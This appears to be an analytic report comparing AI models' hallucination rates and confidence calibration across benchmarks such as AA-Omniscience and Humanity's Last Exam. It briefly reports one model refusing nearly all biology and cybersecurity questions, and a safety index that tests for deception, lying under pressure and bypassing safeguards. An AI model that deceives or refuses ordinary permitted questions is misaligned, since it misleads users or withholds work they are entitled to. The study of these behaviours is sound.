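| Opus 4.8 | v1 (Jul 2026) | max | at most 51% | 36% | at least 18% |
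| Fable 5 | v1 (Jun 2026) | max | 61% | 55% | 21% |
| Fable 5 | v1 (Sep 2026) | max | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Opus 5 | v1 (Jul 2026) | max | at most 58% | 50% | at least 21% |
| Opus 5 | v1 (Aug 2026) | max | 61% | about 62% | 24% |
| Fable 5.1 | v1 (Sep 2026) | max | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Fable 5.2 | v1.1 (Dec 2026) | max | 79% | about 57% | 12% |

Anthropic began with the most cautious models. When the test launched in November 2025, Opus 4.1 had the highest net score, 4.8, because of its low hallucination rate, whereas the rankings of Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 came mostly from accuracy. Out of every 100 questions, Opus 4.5 then answered about ten more correctly than Opus 4.1 and one or two more incorrectly. This was much better than its result on FACTS, perhaps partly because AA-Omniscience includes an explicit invitation to decline.

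Opus 4.7 improved in the same way as Gemini 3.1 Pro, by declining to answer more often. Its net score of 26 on Jackson and colleagues' April 2026 leaderboard and its 36% hallucination rate imply an accuracy of about 46%, the same as Opus 4.6's. Wrong answers fell from 33% to 20% of all questions, which accounts for nearly all of the gain in net score.

Opus 5 lost some of that caution but got more answers right. According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), accuracy rose by 7 points over Opus 4.8, and the hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because the model answered more often when it was uncertain. Whatever Opus 4.8's exact accuracy, this means seven more right answers and about four more wrong ones per 100 questions. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does twice as much harm.

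The trade-off was worse with Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Opus 5. When the same grader marked both Fable models, Fable 5.1's accuracy and share of wrong answers were each 1.8 points higher than Fable 5's, so the net score did not change. Anthropic had reported a nearly identical pattern for Mythos 5.1. Comparing Fable 5.1's 73% rate with Fable 5's launch figure of 55% would double the apparent decline, because half of that gap comes from the difference between Fable 5's two measurements.

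Fable 5.1 has a much higher hallucination rate than Opus 4.1 but gives fewer wrong answers, about 24 per 100 questions compared with 31, because it fails to give the right answer about half as often.

Artificial Analysis does not highlight a hallucination rate for Fable 5.2, but it can be estimated from the model's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67. The difference between them means the model answered 12% of the questions incorrectly. Dividing this by the 21% it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because both scores are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. The rates at the two next-highest effort settings are 59% and 57%.

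Fable 5.2 therefore probably guesses less than Fable 5.1 did. Its accuracy also likely rose by more than the 12 points in the table, because the new question set leaves out some easy questions that were in the old one. However, much of the new set consists of added or corrected questions, so the comparison between the two versions is only rough.

The wrong-answer share changed less steadily across Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. With reasoning on, it was 28% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for Sonnet 4, 32% for Sonnet 4.5 and 28% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4 made the fewest errors but also had the lowest accuracy, at 22% compared with 40% for Sonnet 4.6. Haiku 4.5, the smallest current model in the March data, had a low hallucination rate of 26%, but it answered only 17% of the questions correctly and still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

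### When another model answers

The figures for Fable 5 and its successors include answers from other models, because a fallback model answers the questions that Anthropic's safety filters block. In the June test, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions for Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis counted those answers as Fable 5's. For Fable 5.1, the fallback could be either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and it produced about 4% of the output across the whole Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis also ran Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback.

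If the blocked questions were of ordinary difficulty, blending in Opus 4.8's answers made little difference. If Opus 4.8 got half of them right and gave a wrong answer to 36% of the rest, Fable 5 alone would have had an accuracy of about 62% instead of 61% and a hallucination rate of about 58% instead of 55%. Opus 4.8 guesses less than Fable 5, so its answers make Fable 5 look slightly more cautious than it is.

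The blocked questions are concentrated in certain subjects, though. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that another evaluator, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Opus 4.8 will therefore handle most of the factual questions a biologist asks Fable 5, so the blended score is a poor guide to how accurate those answers will be or how often the model will decline to answer.

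Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On AA-Omniscience, a tester who dropped the fallback would have to count blocked questions as declined, which carries no penalty. On the assumptions above, Fable 5's hallucination rate would fall from 55% to about 46%, and a stricter safety filter would be mistaken for better judgement about what the model knows.

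Anthropic's own figures are much higher, and the fallback explains little of the difference. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters, had a net score of 57 in Anthropic's test on the public questions, compared with 43 for Fable 5.1 in Artificial Analysis' test on the full set. If a fallback answered 9% of Fable 5.1's questions and scored 33 on them instead of 57, the total would drop by only about two points, so the other 12 must have a different cause. Anthropic may have used different instructions or a different grader, or some of the public questions may have been in the model's training data. Anthropic's system card is therefore best used to compare successive Claude models.

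### xAI

| Release | Test | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | v1 (Mar 2026) | – | 28% | 85% | 61% |
| Grok 4 | v1 (Mar 2026) | – | 41% | 64% | 38% |
| Grok 4 Fast | v1 (Mar 2026) | reasoning | 23% | 66% | 51% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | v1 (Mar 2026) | reasoning | 25% | 72% | 54% |
| Grok 4.20, first build | v1 (Apr 2026) | reasoning | at most 34% | 22% | 14–22% |
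| Grok 4.20, second build | v1 (Apr 2026) | reasoning | at most 32% | 17% | 12–17% |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | – | 54% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | – | 20% | at most 20% |

Grok 4 answered 13 more questions in 100 correctly than Grok 3 and declined more of the rest, which together cut wrong answers from 61% to 38%. Jackson and colleagues suggested that its size might explain its high accuracy, since Elon Musk had said that Grok 4 has three trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training.

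Grok 4.1 Fast had a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than Grok 4 Fast, by six points with reasoning and four points without. Accuracy rose slightly, but wrong answers rose by more. xAI's claim that Grok 4.1 Fast hallucinated half as often as Grok 4 Fast is therefore not supported when the model answers from memory. Both findings can be true, because xAI tested its models with web search on.

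The Decoder reported that Grok 4.20, by contrast, hallucinated less than any other model tested but trailed the leaders on general benchmarks. The April leaderboard implies that it also answered fewer questions correctly than Grok 4, which had an accuracy of 41%. At that accuracy, Grok 4.20's hallucination rate of 17% would have given it a net score of 31, enough for second place. It was not in the top three, where the lowest score was 20, so its accuracy was at most 32%.

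The second build of Grok 4.20 gave at least 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Grok 4, but also at least nine fewer right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had cut their errors with almost no loss of correct answers. Grok 4.20 may have declined questions it could have answered, or it may have had less factual knowledge than Grok 4. It was still a large improvement for users who look up facts where a mistake would have serious consequences.

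The hallucination rate then rose to 54% with Grok 4.5, roughly three times the rate of Grok 4.20's second build, before falling to 20% with Grok 4.7. Artificial Analysis (2026), which calls xAI SpaceXAI, dates Grok 4.5 to about a month before Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026. Part of the swing could come from the test, because the grader and the question set both changed in these months. But the rise of 37 points and the fall of 34 are much larger than the shift of about ten points in the Claude models, so most of the swing probably reflects how xAI trained each release.

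### DeepSeek

| Release | Test | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | v1 (Mar 2026) | no reasoning | 25% | 89% | 67% |
| R1 | v1 (Mar 2026) | reasoning | 31% | 90% | 62% |
| R1-0528 | v1 (Mar 2026) | reasoning | 31% | 84% | 58% |
| V3.1 | v1 (Mar 2026) | reasoning | 29% | 80% | 57% |
| V3.1 Terminus | v1 (Mar 2026) | reasoning | 28% | 73% | 52% |
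| V3.2 | v1 (Mar 2026) | reasoning | 33% | 82% | 54% |
| V4 Pro | – | – | – | 94% | – |
| V4.1 Flash, first build | – | – | – | 96% | – |
| V4.1 Flash, later build | – | – | – | about 65% | – |

DeepSeek's models answered more than half of the questions wrongly throughout 2025. The large reduction the company claimed for R1-0528 applied to work on supplied texts. On questions answered from memory, the share answered wrongly fell only from 62% for R1 to 58% for R1-0528. The two models were equally accurate, and R1-0528 declined to answer slightly more often. This suggests that its lower accuracy on SimpleQA also came from declining more often rather than from a loss of knowledge.

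V3.1 Terminus, an update to V3.1, was the most cautious of the 2025 models. V3.2 was about five points more accurate, but its hallucination rate went back up from 73% to 82%, and it answered a slightly larger share of all questions wrong. Without reasoning, V3.2 did much worse. Its hallucination rate was 93%, and it answered 71% of all questions wrong.

V4 Pro almost stopped declining to answer. With a hallucination rate of 94%, it would have needed an accuracy of at least 42% to give no more wrong answers than V3.2. The first build of V4.1 Flash had a rate of 96%, and a later build had a rate of about 65%. If the two builds were equally accurate, the later one gave about a third fewer wrong answers. A drop that large suggests that developers can reduce guessing without training a new model from scratch.

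### Knowing more or declining more

For these four developers, the table splits the change in wrong answers per 100 questions into the effects of accuracy and of declining to answer, as in the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first column of figures shows how much the number of wrong answers would have changed if accuracy had changed but the hallucination rate had not. The second shows the rest of the change. Rounding affects some totals.

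| Step | From accuracy | From declining | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3 Pro | −15 | +2 | −13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | +1 | −18 | −18 |
| Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | −5 | +6 | +2 |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.7 | 0 | −14 | −13 |
| Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | −3 | +6 | +4 |
| Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Grok 3 → Grok 4 | −11 | −12 | −23 |
| Grok 4 Fast → 4.1 Fast | −2 | +5 | +3 |
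| R1 → R1-0528 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| R1-0528 → V3.2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The split is approximate, partly because a model that declines to answer more often also loses some lucky guesses. The grader also changed between the Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 results, though the earlier of the two changes moved scores by only a few points.

Gains from answering more questions correctly have mostly lasted within a developer's main line, with Grok 4.20 as the clearest exception. Gains from declining to answer have lasted less well. Anthropic kept Opus 4.7's caution for one release and then gave up part of it, while xAI lost Grok 4.20's caution and then largely recovered it. DeepSeek lost Terminus's small improvement. Google is the only one of the four that greatly reduced guessing and then reduced it further in a later release, from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

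One likely reason is that accuracy and the readiness to decline a question come from different parts of training. Artificial Analysis has found that accuracy on this test rises strongly with model size among open-weight models. Once a company has built a larger model, its later releases tend to keep that knowledge. The readiness to decline depends more on post-training, which developers redo for every release, often with other aims.

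Reasoning effort can affect a model's hallucination rate as much as a new release does, but more reasoning does not reliably lower the rate. On the March leaderboard, turning reasoning on lowered the rate from 76% to 61% for Opus 4.6 and from 66% to 46% for Sonnet 4.6, although the settings also differed in effort. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 85% at low effort to 91% at high effort, while its accuracy rose by nine points.

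The same leaderboard includes the older OpenAI models that GPT-5 replaced, and the results only partly support OpenAI's claim of fewer hallucinations. GPT-5's hallucination rate of 82% was slightly better than o3's 87%, but GPT-4o's was 59% in its August 2024 version and 38% in its November 2024 version. GPT-5 answered far more questions correctly than either version of GPT-4o, but it also gave wrong answers to more questions, 49% compared with 45% and 30%.

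By December 2026, the two strongest approaches were those of Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of questions correctly and 12% wrongly, and Argon, which answered at most 65% correctly and no more than about 4% wrongly. If Argon's accuracy is close to 65%, it is the better choice when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a right one. If its accuracy is only 50%, the harm must be nearly three times the benefit.

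## Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers than its predecessor because it declined far more questions. But the confidence it states when asked is still far too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it answers fewer than half correctly, while its stated confidence probably averages more than 90%. The exam's organisers have asked models to give a confidence with every answer since early 2025, so their results show whether stated confidence became more realistic as models improved.

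### How the organisers chose the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the exam. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), they and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe its 2,500 questions, which came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the rest ranges from chemistry to classics. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the others require a short exact answer.

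Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, but they could submit only questions that the leading models of late 2024 failed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes how the organising team from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, because it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed, and expert reviewers chose the final set from those.

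This filter makes the models used for it look more overconfident than they were. Suppose a model states 40% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 40 right, which is perfect calibration. If the organisers keep only the 60 questions it got wrong, the model looks badly overconfident, with 40% stated confidence and 0% accuracy.

However, the filter cannot explain most of the early overconfidence. Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not used in the filtering, and their calibration errors still ranged from 73 to 87 points. The filter probably affected their results indirectly, because different models often fail on the same questions.

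### How the test records confidence

The model is prompted for an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then compares the answer with the reference answer and extracts the stated confidence. From these results, Scale Labs computes the root-mean-square calibration error defined earlier, which is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

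The prompt does not mention declining to answer, so a model that lacks the answer can signal this only by stating low confidence. Under the grading instructions, o3-mini records 100% confidence if a response contains no number. A model that replied "I don't know" and stopped would therefore count as wrong with 100% confidence. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, does not penalize that reply.

In 2024, realistic confidence levels on Humanity's Last Exam would have been very low. A model with no idea of the answers should state almost 0% confidence on short-answer questions and no more than 20% on multiple-choice ones, for an average of 5% or less. Han, Lee and colleagues found in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (2025) that o1 stated 93% confidence on average but answered 8% of the questions correctly.

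### Why rising accuracy lowers the error

Calibration error falls as accuracy rises, even if a model's stated confidence never changes. A model that always states 90% confidence on this exam would have an error of 87 points at 3% accuracy, roughly GPT-4o's level, and 35 points at 55% accuracy, roughly the level of the leading model in December 2026.

Adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error gives a simple check for this effect. The sum is the model's *equivalent confidence*, the single percentage that would produce the same error if the model stated it for every answer. In the example, it is 90% at both levels of accuracy. If equivalent confidence stays the same from one release to the next, higher accuracy accounts for the whole fall in the error. If it drops, the newer model's stated confidence has also become more realistic.

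Equivalent confidence should be close to a model's actual average confidence as long as the model is overconfident on nearly all its answers. Han and colleagues published the actual averages for four models, and the two figures differ by no more than three points:

| Model | Equivalent confidence | Actual average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 55% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 77% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 96% |
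| o1 | 91% | 93% |

The actual averages are slightly higher in every case, which is odd because a root-mean-square error over all answers can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. For o1, that gap is 85 points, but the published error is 83. The official calculation probably leaves some answers out, so the published errors may be two or three points too low, which is too little to affect the comparisons below.

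### Results by developer

The table covers the releases whose scores can be matched to a named model. The 2026 figures for named models come from the scoreboard Scale Labs published that May. The names of the two highest entries on the December 2026 scoreboard are uncertain, so they are identified by rank. An asterisk marks models that took only the questions without images, which makes little difference to the scores.

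| Developer | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| | o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| | o3-mini* | 13.4% | 80 | 93% |
| | o4-mini | 18.1% | 57 | 75% |
| | o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 54% |
| | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82 | 89% |
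| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% | 75 | 83% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| xAI | Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87 | 90% |
| DeepSeek | R1* | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| | R1-0528* | 14.0% | 78 | 92% |
| Uncertain | Highest accuracy, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| | Second-highest accuracy, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |

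OpenAI made the largest improvement in calibration that higher accuracy can't explain. From o1 to o3, accuracy rose by 12 points while calibration error fell by 49. The error fell by about half as much from o1 to o4-mini, a smaller model released at the same time as o3.

GPT-5 then reversed more than half of o3's improvement. It answered more questions correctly than o3, but its calibration error was 16 points higher, though still much lower than that of GPT-4o or o1. Its stated confidence is being compared with an unusually strong result from o3, whereas o3 had been an unusually easy baseline for OpenAI's claims about GPT-5's factual errors.

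GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.4, had a lower error than GPT-5 only because it was more accurate. Its accuracy was 19 points higher, but its error was only 12 points lower because its equivalent confidence was also higher. With GPT-5's equivalent confidence, its error would have been about 31 instead of 38.

Google's models became far more accurate, but their stated confidence showed no sign of becoming better calibrated. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 25 points and calibration error fell by 21, slightly less than it would have if stated confidence had stayed constant. Yet on AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the releases that most reduced wrong answers by declining to answer. Google may have trained it to decline when invited to, without changing the confidence it states when asked. A user who relies on its stated confidence would have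 benefited little from the model declining more often.

Anthropic's results show one small improvement in stated confidence, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, when calibration error fell by nine points while accuracy rose by only four. Part of this improvement may come from the question filter, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not Sonnet 4. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.7, a larger model, accuracy rose by 28 points and the error fell by 28, as it would if stated confidence had not changed. Sonnet 5.5, a later model, reached 46.1% accuracy, but Scale Labs lists no calibration error for it.

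DeepSeek's R1-0528 was more accurate than the original R1 but worse calibrated. Its calibration error rose from 73 to 78 points, although the gain in accuracy alone should have lowered it to about 67. This happened even though DeepSeek had claimed a large reduction in hallucinations for the update, and the model guessed slightly less than the original R1 on AA-Omniscience.

Grok 2 is the only xAI model with both an accuracy score and a calibration error. An article on the University of Sydney's website (2026) gives Grok 4's accuracy as 24.5% but doesn't give a calibration error, so these results don't show whether xAI's later models state their confidence more realistically than Grok 2 did.

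### Models with the same accuracy

Comparing models with about the same accuracy removes the effect of accuracy. At about 8% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 had an error of 75 and o1 an error of 83. At 20% to 22%, o3's error was 34 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 72. At about 46%, the second-placed model in December 2026 had an error of 20, compared with 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gaps within pairs are large, especially among the newer models, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't make overconfidence at these levels unavoidable.

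The two leading models of December 2026 reached their lower calibration errors in different ways. The first-place model's error was 50 points below GPT-4o's, and higher accuracy can account for the entire difference. Its accuracy was 52 points higher, while its equivalent confidence was 94%, slightly above GPT-4o's 92%.

The second-placed model's equivalent confidence was 67%, the lowest in the table apart from o3's and clearly more realistic than that of other models with similar accuracy. The model might even have been underconfident rather than overconfident, because with an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, its average stated confidence could have been anywhere from about 25% to about 70%.

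The 2024 models were clearly overconfident. A model that gets 3% of its answers right has almost no room to be underconfident, so a calibration error of 89 can only mean overconfidence. As accuracy approaches 50%, the error can come from overconfidence, underconfidence, or both on different questions. Scale Labs could resolve the ambiguity by adding average stated confidence to its scoreboard, a figure Han and colleagues reported in their study of o3.

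### What lay behind o3's low error

Han and colleagues at Scale examined o3 because its error was much lower than any earlier model's. They wanted to know whether o3 had become better at judging its answers or had only lowered its stated confidence.

They first found that o1 gave high confidence on most answers, whereas o3 spread its confidence almost evenly between 0% and 100%. This brought o3's average confidence down to 55%, much closer to its accuracy of 20%. A wide spread is useful only if answers given with higher confidence are right more often, so they checked this in two ways.

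In one analysis, the researchers kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. In another, they sorted o3's answers into ten bands by stated confidence and calculated the accuracy in each. They also tested the models on GSM8k, simple maths word problems that the models answer almost perfectly, to see whether o3 was too cautious on easy questions.

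| Model | Average confidence, exam | Error, exam | Error with random confidence, exam | Accuracy, GSM8k | Average confidence, GSM8k | Error, GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93% | 83 | 45 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 80 | 42 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 77% | 57 | 39 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3 | 55% | 34 | 36 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

On the exam, o3's stated confidence was hardly better than random confidence. Its error was 34 points, against 36 with random confidence, a difference that Han and colleagues did not consider significant. The other three models did much worse than random because they stated high confidence on almost every question and were nearly always wrong. Across the ten confidence bands, o3's high-confidence answers were also not visibly more accurate than its low-confidence answers.

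A user of o3 would therefore have learned from its stated confidence that its answers to such questions were often doubtful, but not which answers to doubt. This was still more useful than o1's stated confidence, which suggested that nearly all its answers were right.

On the easy maths problems, o3 was underconfident. It got 97% right but stated an average confidence of 84%, with an error of 24 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the other models. If o3 had learned to recognise difficult questions, it should have been almost certain here. Its average confidence was still much higher than on the exam, so it did vary between hard academic questions and simple arithmetic, although not visibly among the exam questions.

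To find out why o3 sometimes stated low confidence on easy problems, Han and colleagues then changed one line of the prompt to ask the model to explain its confidence as well as its answer. The model still gave no reasons for its confidence, but it stopped stating confidence below about 50%. Its average confidence on GSM8k rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9 points, with no loss of accuracy. The new wording did not affect the other models' calibration errors.

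A minor change of wording can move the figure by 15 points, which makes it a fragile measure of what a model can judge. The published results for the new wording cover only GSM8k. If the new wording also removed o3's low confidence scores on the exam, where most answers are wrong, o3's calibration error there would rise, and it could lose part of its advantage over GPT-5. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on a fixed prompt. They note that repeating a question many times and measuring how often the answers agree gives better calibration on SimpleQA, but would take about 100 times as much computing on the exam.

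### Later models against random confidence

The random-confidence check can be extended to later releases with a formula. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and has no connection with whether an answer is right, the expected calibration error for a model with accuracy *a* is

√(1/12 + (½ − a)²).

The first term comes from the spread of the random numbers, and the second from the gap between the accuracy and their average of one half. For o3 the formula gives 41 points, five more than the simulation by Han and colleagues, and its results for their other models are also four to six points higher. The formula's results are therefore best read as slightly high limits.

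| Model | Published error | Error with random confidence, by formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 29 |
| Highest accuracy, December 2026 | 39 | 29 |
| Second-highest accuracy, December 2026 | 20 | 29 |

Five of these six named or leading models from GPT-5 onwards would have had a lower error if their confidence had been chosen at random. Only the second-placed model does better than random by a clear margin, even after subtracting six points from the formula's result.

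A model can have a lower calibration error than random confidence numbers would produce and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. At 46.5% accuracy, a model that stated 66% confidence for every answer would also have an error of about 20, and one that always stated 46.5% would have an error of zero. To rule this out, Scale Labs would need to publish new models' accuracy at different confidence levels, as Han and colleagues did for o3. Without such results, the second-placed model's lower error is good evidence that its stated confidence is more realistic overall, but weak evidence that its confidence in any single answer is informative.

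### Wrong reference answers and revised versions

Some of the exam's reference answers are wrong, so a model can be marked as overconfident when its answer is right and its confidence is justified. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. The question filter, which kept questions that models failed, made the problem worse because a correct answer counted as a failure when the reference answer was wrong.

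After removing common types of faulty question, the organisers had experts check a sample of 300 questions. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, even after the questions' writers had a chance to respond. On a set of biology, chemistry and health questions the share was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. FutureHouse, a research organisation that investigated the exam independently, suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to chemistry and biology questions without images could be wrong.

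Wrong reference answers affect the best models most. If 15.4% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is right 65% of the time scores only 55%, assuming it is equally accurate on all the questions. This would account for about ten of the 39 points of calibration error for the leading model of December 2026. For GPT-4o it would account for only half a point out of 89, because GPT-4o is rarely right and so has few correct answers that could be marked wrong. The published series may therefore understate how far the error has fallen, though correcting the reference answers would not make the leading model well calibrated.

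The ten-point figure is rough because experts can be mistaken too, and not every flaw changes a score. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which revised the questions and tested models on both the original and corrected versions, points out that an error in a question's written rationale doesn't affect the score if the question and answer are sound, since graders use only those two.

The Center for AI Safety also maintains a cleaned-up version, HLE-Rolling, which it updated on 17 September 2026 after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones that the organisers had held back. Correcting an answer in the key usually lowers a confident model's calibration error, while replacing an easy question with a harder one raises it. If a model always states 90% confidence and answers 55% of questions correctly, its error is 35 points.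 Replacing a tenth of the questions, all of which it had answered correctly, with ones it fails would raise that to 45 points. Calibration errors from the original exam and HLE-Rolling are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

The exam's questions are also public, so developers whose models came out after it could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. A model that has memorised an answer can state it correctly and with high confidence, which lowers its calibration error without making its confidence more reliable on new questions. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect this, but Scale Labs does not report models' results on it.

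Recent uses of the exam often omit stated confidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, a newsletter from July 2026, reports only accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol (45.5%) and Claude Fable 5 (46.8%). In September 2026, the exam's organisers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis gives HLE-Diamond a 10% weight in its Intelligence Index and scores it only on accuracy.

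Adding a confidence score to HLE-Diamond would reveal less than it did on the original exam, because the best models now do well on it. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 80% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 90% confidence would have a calibration error of only ten points. The same model could still badly mislead users on harder questions, where far fewer of its answers would be right.

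### Calibration error in a safety ranking

The Center for AI Safety also uses the exam's calibration error to help rank models by safety. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the center's AI Dashboard includes a Risk Index, which averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One test measures miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. The others cover help with dangerous biology questions, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, lying under pressure (the MASK test), strategic deception, and harmful actions in text-based games.

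Most rankings based on the exam use only accuracy, so including calibration in the Risk Index gives developers a reason to improve calibration. But greater capability also improves the index. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every answer and its accuracy rises from 25% to 55%. Its calibration error falls by 30 points. If that error enters the average unchanged, the model's Risk Index improves by five points, although the model is as confident in its wrong answers as before.

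Five points matter on a risk index where the safest model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 33.6 when the dashboard launched in late 2025. The reward for accuracy did not decide the whole ranking, because Gemini 3 Pro led on capabilities but came ninth on risk. Neither position is strong evidence about overconfidence, though, because the average includes five other tests. The Center for AI Safety could remove most of the reward for accuracy by comparing each model's calibration error with that of models of similar accuracy.

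## Questions and problems published after training

Newer models may have memorised some answers to Humanity's Last Exam, because its questions are public. Researchers can rule this out by testing models on material that did not exist when training ended, such as the outcome of a later election or the solution to a later olympiad problem. A model's confidence then has to come from weighing evidence or working through the problem.

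### Unknowable questions and merely new ones

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments for AI systems. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a typical question, which was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026. Nobody could know the answer when the forecasts were due, so an honest reply was a probability. Overconfidence in such replies can be seen only across many forecasts, when events given a 70% chance happen much less often than that.

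A new mathematics problem already has an answer, which a capable solver can find and check. For a test called First Proof, ten researchers each supplied a question they had solved but not yet published, *Nature* reported. A model that fails on such a question can notice the gap in its argument. If it presents the proof as complete anyway, that single response is overconfident. According to *Scientific American*, a basic model given an unsolved problem will either avoid it as too hard or invent a nonsensical solution or citation.

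Questions about recent news belong with tests of ordinary use, because a model with web search can look up the answer.

### From ten forecasts to a calibration error

Suppose a model gives the probability of "yes" on ten questions, and five of the events happen.

| Stated chance of "yes" | Forecasts | Events that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 (75%) | 15 points |
| 60% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 27 points |
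| 20% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 13 points |

Forecasting studies usually measure calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Here that is 0.4 × 15 + 0.3 × 27 + 0.3 × 13 = 18 points. The root-mean-square version used for Humanity's Last Exam gives 19 points.

Forecasting tournaments mostly rank entrants by accuracy scores instead, and the commonest is the Brier score. For each question, it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and squares it. The average over all questions is the score, and lower is better. The example comes to 0.244, hardly better than the 0.250 that a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. The score breaks down into three parts:

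Brier score = uncertainty − separation + miscalibration = 0.250 − 0.042 + 0.036

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. Separation measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and miscalibration is the average squared gap from the table. A new model can therefore get a better Brier score by separating events better while remaining just as overconfident.

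Ten forecasts are far too few to test calibration, because small groups make forecasters look worse calibrated than they are. If a forecaster gives each of three events a 60% chance, the share that happens can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so there will be a gap between forecast and result even if 60% is exactly right.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. All the contracts closed in October or November 2025, after every model's stated knowledge cutoff. Each model answered yes or no and gave a number from 0 to 100, and Nel told the models to be calibrated.

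Nel reported a calibration error of 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 40 points for GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" effort, and concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

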